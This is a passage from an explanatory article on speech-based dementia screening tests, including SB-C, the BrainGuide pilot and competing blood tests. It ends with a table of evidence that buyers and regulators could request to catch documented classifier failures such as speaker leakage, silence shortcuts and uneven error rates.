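Some speech tests already in public use work differently from the Pitt classifiers. One is SB-C, from the German company ki:elements. In *Associations between remote speech‐based and paper‐and‐pencil cognitive assessments*, 91 people who felt that their memory or thinking was declining took it by telephone. They named items in a category and learned a list of 15 words over four attempts. Their scores correlated moderately with those from paper tests.

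SB-C is closer to a standard memory test than to a classifier that detects "uh" in a picture description. Good results for SB-C are therefore weak evidence that picture-description classifiers work, and the problems with those classifiers may not apply to SB-C.

*Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials* examined SB-C in several European cohorts. In *A pilot study to assess the effect of integrating an automated speech‐based assessment into a brain health platform*, Vasallo, Linz and colleagues (2026) added it to BrainGuide, a public website that tens of thousands of people use each year. The team included employees of ki:elements and the drug company Eisai. Users received a score and an estimate of their risk, and the team hoped that those at risk would see a doctor. False positives matter a great deal on a public website because it may attract many people without dementia.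 A rise in doctor's visits would not show that the right people went.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Integration of an Automated Conversational Service Incorporating Speech Analysis in Dementia Care* (Serban and Vaidyanathan, 2026) describes automated calls to people in Britain who already have dementia. Recruitment began in late August 2026, and data collection will last at least six months. The study will mainly test whether the service is practical, but it will also collect speech to develop markers of decline. *£80 million challenge launched to speed up dementia diagnosis* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports that the NHS will test nine technologies, including a remote cognitive assessment, which may not analyse speech.

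Speech tests also compete with blood tests, such as the Alzheimer's test from Roche and Eli Lilly that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in August 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Roche, Eli Lilly get FDA nod for new Alzheimer’s blood test*). Two large laboratory companies plan to offer it. A speech test might still be a cheap way to decide who should have a blood test, but its makers would need to show that it does this better than a few questions from a doctor. Regulatory approval also covers only a particular product and use, so approval of a telephone memory test would not extend to a picture-description classifier.

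It isn't yet clear that screening itself helps. The US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening older adults for cognitive impairment, according to *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*.

### What should a buyer or regulator ask for?

Each request below would help to detect a failure that researchers have already documented in these classifiers or in closely related ones.

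| Ask for | Because |
|---|---|
| The same tasks for patients and controls | About 70% of the patient transcripts in the 2018 study came from tasks that no control did |
| No speaker in both training and test data | A depression classifier fell from 98% to 59% accuracy on new speakers |
| Scores from silence alone and from the examiner's speech alone | Silence alone gave 99% accuracy on the original Pitt recordings |
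| Results from clinics that supplied no training data | A text classifier's AUC was 0.97 on one held-out corpus and 0.52 on another |
| Error rates by language, age, schooling and sex, with the number of people in each group | Classifiers wrongly flagged 33% of healthy multilingual speakers and 13% of others |
| The number of versions tried on the test set | Kurdi's best of 1,344 combinations scored 0.85, but the one chosen without using the test set scored 0.62 |
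| A new test after every software update | A newer version of Whisper lowered accuracy from 85% to 79% |
| Proof that editing a cited cue changes the score | Masking the words that one BERT classifier's maps highlighted barely changed its answers |

The buyer should also ask for the expected number of false alarms at the clinic's own prevalence. To estimate a false-positive rate of about 20% to within five points, a study needs roughly 250 healthy people in each group of interest, about ten times the number of controls in the ADReSS test set.

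An accurate classifier still might not help patients, so the most valuable evidence would be a trial that randomly assigned clinics to use it or continue as usual. Researchers would compare how many people with dementia received a correct diagnosis within a year, and how many people without dementia had unnecessary tests. They should report both numbers separately for people who speak English as a second language.
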